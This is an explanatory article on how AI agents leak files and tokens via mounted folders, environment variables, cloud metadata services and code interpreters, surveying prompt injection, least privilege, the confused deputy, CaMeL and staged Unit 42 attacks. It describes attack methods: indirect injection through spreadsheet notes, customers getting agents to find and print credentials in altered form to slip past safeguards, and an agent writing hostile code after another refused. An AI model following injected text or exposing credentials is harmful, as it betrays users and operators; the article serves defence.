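# How AI agents leak files and tokens: mounted volumes, stolen credentials and vulnerable code interpreters

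## How an AI agent comes to hold files, credentials and a code interpreter

An AI agent is a language model that completes a task by repeatedly choosing and carrying out actions through tools. A tool may be a web search, a database query or a command line. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, finds the tool calls in that text, runs them and enforces the agent's permissions. For example, OpenAI's Codex is an agent that writes and edits software on a programmer's own machine.

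AI agents usually get a folder of files, credentials for outside services, and a code interpreter, which runs code the model has written and returns the output to it. They need the interpreter partly because language models are poor at arithmetic. Park's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II*, a study for the security company Trend Micro, describes how models make up for this by turning a question into a script and using the result. Programming agents also need to run their code to see whether it works. All of this access is useful, but any of it can expose private files or working credentials to someone who should not have them.

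### One request, from the question to the chart

Suppose a small retailer runs an agent on a rented cloud machine. An employee saves a sales spreadsheet in a project folder, which is the agent's workspace, and asks the agent to plot monthly sales by region.

The harness first assembles a prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what the prompt contains in Codex: general instructions, definitions of the tools the model may call, a description of the file and network permissions, the current folder, and finally the user's message. The harness sends the prompt to the model, which either answers or requests a tool call. Here the model cannot answer yet because the prompt does not include the spreadsheet's contents. It writes a few lines of Python that open the file and print the column names, then requests a tool call to run them in the interpreter.

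The interpreter runs inside a sandbox, an environment meant to limit which files, networks and system functions the code can reach. The machine that runs the sandbox is called the host. Park reconstructed how OpenAI built this part of ChatGPT. When the model has code to run or the user uploads a file, a new container starts, which is one kind of sandbox. A small web server in the container receives the model's code and passes it to a Jupyter kernel, the program that runs code for Jupyter notebooks. The user's files go into a single data folder. The retailer's agent works in much the same way, except that its data folder is the workspace on the host, which the harness has mounted into the sandbox.

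The Python code opens the spreadsheet through that mount and prints the column names. The result comes back as plain text. *Code execution tool*, Anthropic's documentation for Claude's interpreter, describes a command's result as its normal output, its error messages and a return code, which is zero for success. The harness appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, and the model uses the column names to write the plotting code. If that code fails, perhaps on an odd date format, the harness returns the error message and the model tries again. Once the chart exists as an image file, the model stops requesting tools and writes a closing message to the employee. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before that point.

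The loop handles secrets the same way it handles sales figures. If the script prints a password along with the column names, the password enters the prompt too. Codex sends the whole conversation so far with every request, mainly so that OpenAI's servers don't have to keep a copy between requests, and it condenses the history only when the text passes a set length. It therefore sends a password printed in the second step again in the third, and quite possibly still sends it many steps later.

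Anthropic's code interpreter gives each command an empty output folder and, when the command ends, returns any files at the top level of that folder. Anything the code writes elsewhere stays in the container.

The sandbox also covers less of the agent than a user might assume, because Codex applies it only to the command-line tool that Codex supplies. Many agents also use MCP servers, programs that offer tools or data through the Model Context Protocol, which must enforce their own limits. If the retailer's agent fetched exchange rates through an MCP server, that server would run with whatever access its installer gave it.

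### The mounted folder

A mount makes a folder from one place appear in another. *Bind mounts*, a page in the manual for the widely used container system Docker, describes the basic form, in which a file or directory on the host appears at a chosen path inside the container. Both sides work on the same files, so the interpreter reads the corrected figures after the employee saves a spreadsheet, and any chart it saves appears in the employee's folder. Docker reserves "volume" for a directory that it creates in its own storage area, but writers on agent security tend to use "mounted volume" for any folder outside the sandbox that code inside can read and often write to.

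Without a mount, somebody has to upload each file, upload it again after each change, and download the results. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a test investment assistant in 2025 and describes mounting a host directory as the common way for an agent and its interpreter to exchange files. The tool's description or the agent's instructions often include the directory's path because the agent needs it for ordinary work. Anyone who can get the agent to repeat its instructions can then learn the path too.

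Docker bind mounts are writable by default. A process in the container can then create, change or delete files on the host, including system files if the mount includes them, and this can disrupt programs unrelated to Docker. A read-only option prevents these changes, but if the folder holds a key file, code in the sandbox can still open it and print the key.

For theft, the breadth of the mount matters more. The retailer could share one read-only folder that holds only the spreadsheet and a second, empty folder for the chart. Sharing the entire home directory would be simpler to set up, but it would also expose login keys for other servers, cloud settings and old exports of customer data. Unit 42 advises against broad or persistent mounts, such as the home directory, and suggests keeping temporary data in memory instead. A mount can also be broader than it looks, because Docker by default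 includes any other mounts inside the shared folder. On Linux kernels older than version 5.12, these inner mounts stay writable even when the outer one is read-only.

Copying files into the sandbox avoids sharing the originals. Anthropic's interpreter works on files uploaded by the user or the application, in a container with no internet access, so the code never touches the user's disk. But the copies can remain after the task ends. A later request can reopen the same container for up to 30 days after its creation, and Anthropic retains the container's data for up to 30 days. Output files that the code saves for download persist until someone deletes them.

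### Tokens, scope and expiry

An agent can plot a local spreadsheet without a password, but many related tasks require one. For example, last year's figures may be stored in an online drive, or the agent may have to post the finished chart to the company's chat service.

A crude way to give a program access to a user's account is to give it the user's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the standard behind many of the screens that ask a user to let one service use another, lists the problems with this. The program has to store the password, typically in readable form. It gets far more access than it needs, with no time limit. The user can revoke that access only by changing the password, which also locks out every other program that uses it. OAuth instead gives the program an access token, a string that represents specific permissions for a set period.

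A token's scope is the set of actions it permits. For the retailer, a token that can read one folder of the online drive would be enough. If the agent used that token to try to delete a file, the drive would refuse the request. A token's expiry is when the service stops accepting it. In their companion standard on token use, Jones and Hardt (2012) give a sample token a lifetime of 3,600 seconds, or one hour.

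That standard deals with the bearer token, a credential that works for anyone who presents it, without proof of ownership. A thief who copies one can do everything the agent could do with it, from any computer, and the service can't tell the two apart by the token alone. For this reason Jones and Hardt require encrypted connections. They also discourage putting tokens in web addresses, because servers tend to log those addresses.

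To save the user from signing in again every hour when the access token expires, the server that issues access tokens can also issue a refresh token. The program exchanges it for a new access token of the same or narrower scope. The program sends the refresh token only to the issuing server, never to the drive or chat service, so fewer systems handle it. The refresh token is also more useful to a thief, because the access token in the sample above expires within the hour, while someone holding the refresh token may be able to get new access tokens until the owner notices and revokes it, unless the issuing server also checks which program is asking.

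### Where the credentials sit

Software usually looks for credentials in standard places. The programming libraries for AWS, Amazon's cloud business, check a series of sources, stop at the first valid credential and renew it automatically when it expires, without the programmer writing any code for this. A script the model writes for the retailer can therefore act under the machine's cloud identity without containing a key or code to request one, provided that the sandbox lets it reach one of those sources.

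The simplest place to keep a credential is an environment variable, a named value that a program receives from the operating system when it starts and normally passes on to any program it launches. Developers like environment variables because they keep keys out of the source code. Codex, for instance, can read the key for another company's model from a variable that the user names. If the harness launches a code interpreter without clearing these variables, the interpreter inherits all of them, and one line of code can print them.

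Developers often keep a project's keys in a file called .env in the project folder. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by the chip company's in-house attack team, lists such files among the secrets an attacker may find even in the current workspace. Cloud tools also keep configuration and credential files, usually in the home directory, next to the folder of keys for logging in to other machines. A narrow mount excludes the home directory but still exposes a .env file stored in the same folder as the spreadsheet.

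The metadata service is a local address from which a cloud machine can fetch facts about itself, such as its name and network settings. If the owner has given the machine a cloud role, the service also supplies temporary credentials for that role. An agent's code often gets its execution role this way. The execution role is the cloud identity the code runs under, and it determines what the credentials allow. According to AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata*, AWS rotates these credentials and makes new ones available at least five minutes before the old ones expire. Anyone who has copied all three parts (an access key, a secret key and a session token) can also use the credentials away from the machine.

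The metadata service's main protection is that outsiders cannot reach it. According to AWS's *Use instance metadata to manage your EC2 instance*, the data is not protected by authentication or cryptography, and potentially any software on the machine can read it. AWS advises customers not to store passwords there. Google's service requires a special header with each request, as Unit 42 notes, and AWS has a method in which the caller first obtains a session token, valid for between one second and six hours. These steps help when someone tricks a web tool into fetching the address, because a simple fetch does not include them. But code in an interpreter can perform them as easily as any legitimate program, if the network allows the requests.

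The harness also needs its own login to identify the user to the company that runs the model. According to OpenAI's *Authentication*, Codex stores its login details either in a plain text file in the user's home directory or in the operating system's credential store, and renews the tokens during use. OpenAI tells users to treat the file like a password. Signing in normally requires a browser, which a rented cloud machine often lacks, so one of OpenAI's fallbacks is to sign in on another machine and copy the file over. OpenAI also explains how to copy the file into a container, so a user can put a login token inside a sandbox by following the official instructions.

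### Containers, userspace kernels and microVMs

To open a file or a network connection, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The common kinds of sandbox differ in which kernel handles the request.

A container is a set of processes that run on the host's kernel but have their own view of files and the network. It starts quickly and uses little memory. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a paper on sandboxes for agents, notes that a kernel bug affects every container on a host because they all share the same kernel.

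A userspace kernel sits between a program and the host's kernel. gVisor, a well-known example, runs on the host as an ordinary application. It intercepts the program's system calls and handles them in its own code, which slows the program somewhat.

A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Hostile code that takes over this kernel still has to break out of the virtual machine monitor, the program that runs the virtual machine, to reach the host. Firecracker, the monitor that AWS uses for Lambda and Fargate, starts a machine in the low hundreds of milliseconds, so it is practical to give every job a new one.

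*SideKernel* (2026), which presents a microVM sandbox for Apple computers, treats microVMs as stronger than containers because of their architecture. It does not settle how microVMs compare with Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS, where programs share the host's kernel and the kernel enforces a policy on them. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) measured such differences across five products.

Whichever kernel it runs on, a sandbox covers more than permission checks in the harness because operating-system controls apply to every process, however it started. A harness can inspect a command before it runs, but NVIDIA's team points out that it can't monitor what happens once the command starts another program.

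Sandboxed code can reach a mounted folder however strong the kernel boundary is, because someone mounted the folder to give it that access. Docker Desktop, the version of Docker for personal computers, runs its containers inside a Linux virtual machine and still passes folders from the user's disk through to them. Similarly, network rules decide whether code can reach the metadata service, and those rules can be strict or lax with either a container or a microVM. If the retailer moved its interpreter from a container to a microVM but kept the same mount and network settings, the .env file next to the spreadsheet would be no safer.

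### Prompt injection

An agent's prompt mixes text from the user, the company that built the agent, and whoever wrote the files and pages the agent reads. Codex labels the items in a prompt to show how much weight each should carry, but the model still receives them all as one long sequence.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Suppose the retailer has configured its agent to title every chart with the name of the data file. If an employee tells the agent to ignore that rule and title a chart "Bananas", and it does, the employee has carried out a harmless direct injection. Now suppose the employee asks only for the chart, but a supplier who filled in part of the spreadsheet has written in the notes column that assistants reading the file should title their charts "Bananas". If the agent uses that title, the injection is indirect, because it arrived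 in content the agent read, which the employee may never have seen.

The supplier has no account on the retailer's machine but has steered a program that does. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. The remark asked only for a silly title, which is harmless, but a different remark could cause harm because the same agent can open every file in the mount and run any code the sandbox allows.

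### Who may cause a leak

The user may be the attacker, which matters much more when an agent serves many customers with one set of credentials than when an employee works on her own files. Unit 42 carried out nine attacks on its investment assistant. In eight of them the attacker was an ordinary end user, and the victims were the assistant's owner and sometimes its other users. Some of these attacks don't need an injection. If a tool fails to check who owns a record, a customer can ask for someone else's.

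Anyone who can plant text on a web page that the assistant may visit can carry out the ninth attack. NVIDIA's team regards this indirect route as the primary threat to programming agents. It says the planted text can also arrive through code repositories, proposed changes to them, their edit histories, the instruction files that agents read on starting work, and replies from MCP servers. These attackers don't need access to the agent, but they do have to guess or find out what it can reach.

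A malicious package or skill can do harm without first manipulating the model. A package is a bundle of ready-made code that a script loads, for instance to read an unusual spreadsheet format, and it runs with all the access the interpreter has. A skill is a set of written instructions and scripts that extends what an agent can do, and NVIDIA warns that the scripts can run as soon as the agent calls the skill. Anthropic's interpreter has no internet connection, so it cannot install new packages while it runs. This removes part of the risk but limits the model to the libraries already installed.

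Another tenant is a different customer whose code runs on the same host, as is normal in cloud services. Even if the retailer mounts only one narrow folder and vets every package, it could still lose data if that customer finds a bug in a kernel they share. The kind of isolation therefore matters here, but the retailer can often influence it only by choosing a provider.

Files and tokens can also leak without an attacker. Anthropic warns in its documentation that when an application gives Claude two places to run code, one in Anthropic's container and one on the user's own system, the model can confuse them and use the wrong tool. A more ordinary mistake might start with a plotting script that fails to connect to the online drive. To find the cause, the model prints all the environment variables, which puts the drive's key in the conversation. If it then saves a log of the session to the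 shared project folder, everyone with access to that folder has the key too.

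## Why these kinds of access combine into a leak

The retailer's agent needs a spreadsheet, a place to run code and perhaps a token for the online drive. Each is reasonable to grant on its own. A leak requires a combination of something worth taking, a way to send it out, and an attacker or a mistake that causes it to be sent. Most of the theory behind this is decades older than language models.

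### Least privilege

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, lists eight principles for designing protection into a computer. The best known is least privilege, which says that every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit after a misuse.

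Their principle of fail-safe defaults is to start from no access and then list what to permit. A mistake in a list of permissions makes a legitimate request fail, so people notice it, but a forgotten entry in a list of prohibitions lets the access through, possibly for years. Mounting only the sales spreadsheet follows both principles, while mounting the whole home directory with a rule against opening the key folder follows neither.

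Least privilege is hard to apply to agents because nobody knows in advance what they will be asked to do. Whoever sets up the retailer's agent has to guess what employees will later ask for, and will tend to grant enough access for all of it. Agents also keep permissions after the subtask that needed them ends. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, calls this lingering authority. PORTICO, one of the systems in the survey, issues temporary permissions and withdraws each as soon as its subtask is complete.

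An agent can leak data even if it has only the rights its task requires. For example, one that plots sales and posts the chart to a chat service must read the figures and send something out, so the smallest workable set of rights already includes a source and a channel. Saltzer and Schroeder treat this as a separate problem called confinement, which is how to let a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release the data.

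### The confused deputy and ambient authority

The term "confused deputy" comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a story about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, in a system directory. The compiler had permission to write to that directory because it recorded usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

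The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until someone gave the compiler its extra permission. Hardy considers the obvious fixes, but refusing any file in the system directory would block legitimate requests, and a list of sensitive files would need updating whenever somebody added one. He argues that the compiler drew authority from two sources, its user and its own permission, and had no way to specify which one applied to a given write. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two.

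Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a resource and authorize its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for his own output file, but he could not give it one for the billing file because he would not have one.

The retailer's agent is in a worse position than the compiler because it may act with the employee's file rights, the company's drive token and the machine's cloud role, all while reading text from a supplier. If a remark in the notes column names a private file and the agent opens it, the supplier has only had to name the file, because the agent already had permission to open it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the related point that a valid credential may get an agent into a system without settling which actions anyone has authorized.

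Ambient authority makes this easy. *Capability Myths Demolished*, by Miller, Yee and Shapiro, defines it as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. When a Unix program tries to open a file, the system allows or refuses the request based on the account the program runs under. The program never presents a credential for that particular file, so it can use any right its user has. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), applies the term to skills that run on the user's own machine, where they get the environment variables, configuration files and network access of the program that launched them. The AWS libraries' automatic search for credentials is another example.

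A bearer token avoids part of the problem because a program has to present it. But it resembles the keys in a simple model that Miller and colleagues examine, where capabilities are keys that people can copy. The model assumes that nobody can get a key unless its holder decides to give it away, which an agent that takes instructions from a spreadsheet cannot guarantee.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

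In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns users against giving an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally all at once. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content, and the agent can follow them, read the private data and send it to the attacker. Willison argues that models cannot reliably tell whose instructions they should follow.

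The remedy is to remove one of the three kinds of access. Willison does not accept a filter as a substitute. He argues that a product that catches 95% of attacks fails by the standards of web security, because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction until one version gets through.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule and widens it. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

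- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" covers harms other than theft, such as deleting records or making payments. The retailer could drop A by letting the agent read only spreadsheets that staff have written. It could drop B by running the agent on sample data in an isolated machine, or drop C by having an employee send the finished chart. If a task needs all three, Meta wants a person to approve the agent's actions, or some other reliable check. An agent may also change configuration partway through a task, for example by browsing the open web first and then losing its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. It must not regain that ability afterward, because anything planted on a web page it read is still in the prompt.

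Willison objected to the rule in *Prompt injection*, a series on his blog. Meta's diagram had marked every pair of properties as safe, but he pointed out that an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm even without private data. Meta replaced "safe" with "lower risk". Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system, so an agent without B can alter only things that don't matter. That answers the objection, but it makes the rule depend on someone's judgment of what is sensitive. A company might not count its chat service as sensitive, for example, yet a false sales figure posted there could do damage without any leak.

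The rule also applies to only one session at a time, so it can miss an attack that carries over through saved files. An agent might read a hostile web page in one session and save notes in the workspace. In a later session with access to private data, an agent might read those notes as the company's own. Both sessions would satisfy the rule if the notes counted as trusted in the second one.

### Tracking where data came from

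One way to close that gap is to record each value's origin. This idea was in use by 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder mentioned ADEPT, a system that labelled each output file with the highest classification of anything that had gone into it. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk later gave the first formal definition, in a programming-language setting, of a program free of confused-deputy attacks. They related it to information-flow integrity, which requires that untrusted data not influence trusted operations.

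Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies this approach to agents. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts. Suppose an employee asks the agent to plot monthly sales and send the chart to the contact named in the notes column.

1. A privileged model sees the employee's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the spreadsheet. It writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python: read the file, find the contact's address, draw the chart, send it.
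2. An interpreter runs the program. It stores the spreadsheet's contents in a variable that the privileged model never reads.
3. To find the address in free text, the interpreter passes the notes to a quarantined model, which has no tools. That model returns an address, and the interpreter stores it as another variable.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. The chart inherits tags from the spreadsheet.
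5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that inspects the tool, its arguments and their tags, and then allows or denies the call.

Suppose the supplier has written in the notes that the agent should also email the customer list. The plan has no such step, and the quarantined model has no tools to carry it out. A subtler note might get the quarantined model to return the supplier's private address instead of the contact's. The plan would then run as written but send the chart to the wrong person. The tags can prevent this, because a policy can refuse to send company figures to anyone who is not among their permitted readers. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives a changed recipient and a changed file name as examples of what CaMeL blocks this way. The policy would also refuse to send the chart to the real contact if nobody had listed her as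 a reader.

CaMeL checks each tool call separately against its policies while the program runs. CaMeLoT also checks the entire plan before any tool runs, so a company can require, for example, an approval step before an irreversible action.

This design makes agents less convenient. The retailer's agent printed the column names before writing its plotting code, but CaMeL's planner has to write the code without seeing them. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that agents under CaMeL needed a full description of each tool's output format to do reasonably well. Even so, on a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, success fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest.

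Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that the guarantee fails when agents call other agents. They built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague named Julie. A database entry contained an instruction to send the data to an outside address. The agent that read the database and the agent in charge both kept to their plans. But the agent in charge pasted the summary, which included the planted instruction, into its message to the third agent, which sends notifications. The third agent treated the whole message as its user's instruction, so its planner added an email to the outside address. They call this boundary laundering. Their fix sends instructions and data between agents separately and keeps the tags attached.

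In a larger test, with 949 attacked tasks per model, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL applied to each agent separately, and never with the repair. These tests used no policies, so the results concern attacks that add new actions, not attacks that change an address inside an approved action.

### Which sources can reach which channels

The table below applies the theory to the retailer's agent in a careless setup, with a broad mount, inherited environment variables and open network access. The rows list sources of private data, and the columns list ways that data can leave. A name lookup is a request to turn a website's name into a numeric address, and the name itself can carry a little data. An allowed service is one that the network rules deliberately permit.

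| Source | Web request | Name lookup | Allowed service | Reply to the user | File later read by the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mounted files | A script uploads the customer list | A script sends a short file piece by piece | A script saves the list to an outsider's account | The agent quotes a file that this user may not open | A script copies a private file into a shared folder |
| Environment variables | A script sends the drive's key to a website | A short key fits in one lookup | A script posts the key in a shared channel | The agent repeats an error message that includes the key | A script writes every variable to a log |
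| Metadata credentials | A script fetches the credentials and sends them on | The credentials take several lookups | A script stores them in an outsider's document | The agent shows them while explaining a cloud error | A script saves them in a settings file |
| Conversation | The model puts an earlier password in a web address | The model puts the password in a name | The agent pastes earlier messages into a ticket | An image link in the answer carries earlier text to an outside server | The harness saves a transcript in the project folder |

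All 20 cells in the table are filled, and each one is a leak path. The table covers two parts of the trifecta, private data and external communication. The third part, untrusted content, can trigger a leak, but so can a dishonest user or a badly written debugging script.

Some controls put the data in one row of the table out of the agent's reach. The retailer can mount only the spreadsheet, which exposes that file but nothing else in the home directory. It can start the interpreter with no environment variables. For metadata credentials, it can block the sandbox from reaching the service's address or give the machine no cloud role. The conversation is the hardest to remove because the model needs it to work, but the retailer can keep secrets out of it, for instance with a credential proxy, and start a new session for each unrelated task.

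Other controls remove columns. Cutting off all egress removes the web-request and allowed-service columns, and the name-lookup column too if the block includes lookups. An allowlist of websites is weaker because it leaves the allowed-service column in place. Willison describes how the security company PromptArmor got files out of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, in January 2026. Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's own servers, so the attack uploaded the files there under the attacker's account. To remove that column, the rules have to check the account as well as the destination.

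The application can limit leaks in the reply column by displaying answers without loading outside images or showing links the model wrote. This doesn't help when the user is the attacker, because the answer itself is the leak. Only a control on the row helps then, such as checking whether the user is allowed to see each record. For the last column, the agent can write to a separate output folder that no program on the host opens automatically, and someone can review the folder's contents before sharing them.

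Removing a row clears five cells and removing a column clears four. More importantly, a row control still works if the attacker finds a channel nobody had considered, and a column control still works if the folder contains a secret everyone had forgotten. The retailer probably can't list every old export in its home directory or every way a script can signal to the outside, so it has reason to use both.

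### How long a stolen token works

A token differs from a leaked file in that it goes on giving access until it expires or someone revokes it. Let a token have a lifetime L, and suppose a thief is equally likely to copy it at any moment t of that life. The time left is L − t, and its average is

(1/L) ∫₀ᴸ (L − t) dt = L/2.

A 12-hour token therefore gives the thief six hours on average, and a 15-minute token gives seven and a half minutes. The thief gets almost the full lifetime if the agent fetches a new token at the start of each task and reads the planted text in the first file it opens.

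The longer a thief waits to use a stolen token, the more likely it is to have expired. After a delay d, the share of stolen tokens that still work is 1 − d/L, where L is the token's lifetime, or zero once d exceeds L. After ten minutes, about 99% of the 12-hour tokens still work, compared with a third of the 15-minute ones. After an hour, 92% of the 12-hour tokens still work and none of the 15-minute ones do. But an attacker who has automated the theft can use the token immediately, and seven minutes may be enough to copy a folder from an online drive.

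Short-lived credentials help only if code in the sandbox can't reach the means of renewing them. Suppose a 15-minute access token sits in the same file as a 30-day refresh token, and a thief copies both. If the issuing server accepts the refresh token from anyone, the thief keeps access until it expires, on average 15 days later. That is 2,880 times as long as the average of seven and a half minutes with the access token alone, and 60 times as long as the average with a 12-hour token and no refresh token. The metadata service poses a similar problem while hostile code is still running in the sandbox, because the code can request each new set of credentials as AWS rotates them.

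Copying a key-bound token is not enough to use it, because the user also needs a private key. DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) is an OAuth extension for such tokens that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2023 as RFC 9449. The agent's software creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and sends the public one to the server that issues tokens, which ties the token to that public key. With every request to the drive, the software sends a newly signed proof that covers the type of request, the address, the time, a one-off identifier and a fingerprint of the token. The drive checks the signature against the key tied to the token. For programs that cannot keep a password secret, the issuing server also ties the refresh token to the key.

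How much this helps depends on where the private key is. A thief with only the token can't sign new proofs, so the average exposure drops from L/2 to practically nothing. If the private key was in the same mounted folder, the thief has both, and the average exposure returns to L/2. AWS credentials have a similar weakness, because programs sign requests with a secret key that the metadata service gives to any code that requests it. If a security chip or a separate process holds the private key, code in the sandbox can request signatures but can't see the key. Hostile code can then misuse the token while it runs, and perhaps prepare some proofs for later. The service can limit this advance preparation by requiring each proof to include a random value that the service recently supplied.

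DPoP doesn't prevent confused deputy attacks. If planted text causes the agent to share a drive folder with an outsider, the agent's own software signs the request and the drive accepts it.

### How far the theory goes

If the theory is right, an agent with a source, a channel and untrusted text can leak, and removing any one of them stops that kind of theft. The vendors' repairs are consistent with this. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such thefts by mid-2025, and says vendors usually responded by closing the outward channel. OpenAI later offered that repair as a ChatGPT setting called Lockdown Mode, which limits outbound requests, although planted text can still distort an answer. Willison reports that OpenAI's security chief said the mode removes some functionality and is meant for people at elevated risk.

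The theory can't predict how often leaks will happen. The number of leaks in a year is roughly the number of hostile texts an agent reads, times the chance that the model obeys one, times the chance that the path the attack needs is open. Closing that path reduces the last factor to zero, but the table doesn't cover the other two.

The test by Peters-Gill and colleagues shows how much the second factor can vary. Without CaMeL, the models had the same tools and faced the same attacks, which succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. The rate was also low for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, at 2.1%, but that may be because the model was too weak to carry out many of the attacks rather than because it showed good judgment. It completed just 28% of the ordinary tasks.

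Success rates measured on a fixed set of attacks can also mislead. For a test that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, Trajectory Labs made 720 injection attempts against recent Claude models in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and none succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be about 0.4%. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that the protection could catch a malicious package whose setup instructions look routine. An October 2025 study he describes gives some reason for caution. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

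The theory is also less developed for leaks without an attacker. Rashidi cites measurements in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%, and found no access-control paper in the survey that dealt with them. None of the surveyed mechanisms addressed mistakes in writing the policy, either. If the retailer fills in the table from its intended configuration, but somebody mounted the parent folder by accident, the retailer will cross out cells that are still open.

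## Attacks staged on test agents

In 2025, Unit 42 attacked an investment assistant made up of three agents. An orchestration agent talked to the customer and assigned work to the other two. A news agent searched the web and read pages. A stock agent looked up share prices, read and changed a database of portfolios, and ran Python in a code interpreter to draw charts. The customers and their transactions were fictitious.

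Unit 42 built the assistant twice, once in CrewAI and once in AutoGen, both open-source frameworks for building agents. The two versions had the same instructions, language models and tools, so any attack that worked on both probably exploited the design or settings rather than the code of one framework. Each attack started in a new session, with nothing carried over from earlier conversations.

Two of the nine attacks used the interpreter to steal credentials. In three others, the attacker obtained a list of the agents, their instructions, and the descriptions of their tools. In the remaining four, the attacker reached a private web server through the page reader, copied a database table by hiding a database command in a tool's input, looked up another customer's transaction by its number, and planted text on a web page that made the assistant send out the conversation.

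### Credential files in the mounted folder

The first theft worked only if someone had left credential files in the host folder that the interpreter's container could read. The agent also had to know the folder's path, and a customer's request had to be able to reach the interpreter. The last two conditions hold in normal use, because the agent saves charts in the folder and customers ask for charts.

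The attacker was an ordinary customer who asked the stock agent to search the folder for credentials. The orchestration agent forwarded the request, the model wrote a search script, the interpreter ran it, and the assistant put the result in its reply. The attacker also asked for the output in an altered form, because most leading models have safeguards against printing secrets. A check that only looks for recognizable keys in the answer could also miss credentials altered this way.

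The theft did not require breaking out of the container, because the interpreter inside it could read files that this customer was not allowed to read. Blocking internet access would not have helped, since the stolen data left in the reply. The theft would have failed if the container had mounted only a folder created for that session, with that customer's files in it.

### The cloud machine's access token

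The second theft works without a misplaced file if the assistant runs on a cloud machine with a service account (Google's term for an identity that software uses) and the container can reach the metadata service. The customer again asked the stock agent to run a script, which requested the service account's access token, included the header that Google requires, and printed the token for the assistant to return.

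Unit 42 warns that a thief might use the token to impersonate the agent or its tools, or go on to attack the cloud systems behind them.

No network rule stopped the container from reaching the metadata address. With such a rule, the script would have returned an error. A service account with few or no permissions would have limited the damage if the rule failed. A page reader that runs outside the container needs its own network rule, and the attack on the private web server succeeded because the page reader had none.

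### The attacks on other models

These results show that both paths exist in a system set up this way. The testers chose what to mount and which addresses the container could reach, so we can't infer from the results how common this setup is in real systems. The article also gives no success rates, so readers can't tell whether a request worked every time or once in 50 attempts.

In *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI*, Nguyen and Husain (2025) built a seven-agent student information system in both AutoGen and CrewAI. They tested each version on five models with 13 requests, most of them modelled on Unit 42's, and ran each combination once, for 130 runs in total. The agents rejected 52.3% of the requests on AutoGen and 30.8% on CrewAI, which suggests that the framework does matter.

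In Nguyen and Husain's full table of results, every request that succeeded on AutoGen also succeeded on CrewAI with the same model, and another 14 succeeded only on CrewAI. Six of those 14 came from one model, Grok 2. With GPT-4o, which they say Unit 42 used, the frameworks differed on only one request. The original conclusion that most weaknesses do not depend on the framework may therefore be about right for GPT-4o but too strong for other models.

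The file search and the metadata request each counted as a success in five of the ten combinations of model and framework, but never with GPT-4o. The GPT-4o result is hard to reconcile with the original demonstration, although differences in wording or model version, or chance, could explain it.

"Success" was also defined loosely. It included attempts that something outside the model then blocked, and nobody could have obtained a real Google token because the test did not run on Google's cloud. In one run, Grok 2 invented a secret instead of searching for one. One of the 13 requests was a legitimate baseline query, yet it counted as an attack when the agent answered it. The percentages are better evidence of differences between set-ups than of the chance of a real theft.

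A refusal by one agent may not stop an attack either. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025) describes an AutoGen experiment in which the programming agent refused to write hostile code. The file-reading agent then wrote some itself, with a warning that it was dangerous and should not be run. A third agent, whose job was to execute code, ran it.

Unit 42 stressed in 2025 that neither framework was itself vulnerable, but in 2026 CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, listed four vulnerabilities in CrewAI. One was caused directly by CrewAI's code interpreter tool.

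### Five defences

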